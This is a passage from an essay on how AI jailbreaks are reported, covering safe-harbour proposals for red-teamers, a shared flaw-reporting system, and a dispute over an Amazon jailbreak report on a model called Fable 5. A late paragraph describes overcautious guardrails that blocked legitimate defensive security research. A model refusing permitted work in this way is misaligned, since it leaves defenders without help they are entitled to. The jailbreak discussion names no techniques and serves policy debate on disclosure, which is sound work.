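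Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that this kind of uncertainty discourages independent research. They asked developers to commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect them from losing their accounts. They considered programmes for selected researchers a poor substitute because the developer chooses who gets in.

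A safe harbour has a drawback for the developer, because someone planning an attack could claim to be a researcher, and the early stages of malicious and honest work may look identical. The developer would need a way to tell them apart, such as requiring researchers to register in advance or report what they find. Anonymous forum users might refuse to do either, so a safe harbour would probably help academics and security professionals more than hobbyists.

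### Where a report should go

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and colleagues, recommends a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared system matters because a jailbreak often works on several companies' models, but a report made through a bounty goes only to the company that pays it.

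The Fable 5 dispute shows what can go wrong without such a system. Amazon's report reached the White House, but on the day of the suspension Anthropic could say only that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. Axios does not say whether Amazon had told Anthropic first. Under the CNAS proposal, government agencies would have received the report through a standing process and assessed its severity before choosing a response.

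Anthropic has since promised to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for testing. This should help when a find reaches Anthropic first, but less when it goes straight to officials, as Amazon's did. The suspension may also have made developers more nervous about inviting outsiders to look for flaws, since Anthropic lost weeks of business after a report reached the government.

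Even a report that reaches the right people can lead to a bad fix. Moussouris argued that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully block the behaviour in Amazon's report without making the model worse at defensive work, and in a later article complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders. Resilient Cyber's author ran into these guardrails when the system switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 during a search for research on jailbreaks.

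Anthropic had partly relaxed its restrictions by September. Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities, although its classifiers are still meant to block users from developing exploits. Much of what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 in June would therefore no longer count as a jailbreak.
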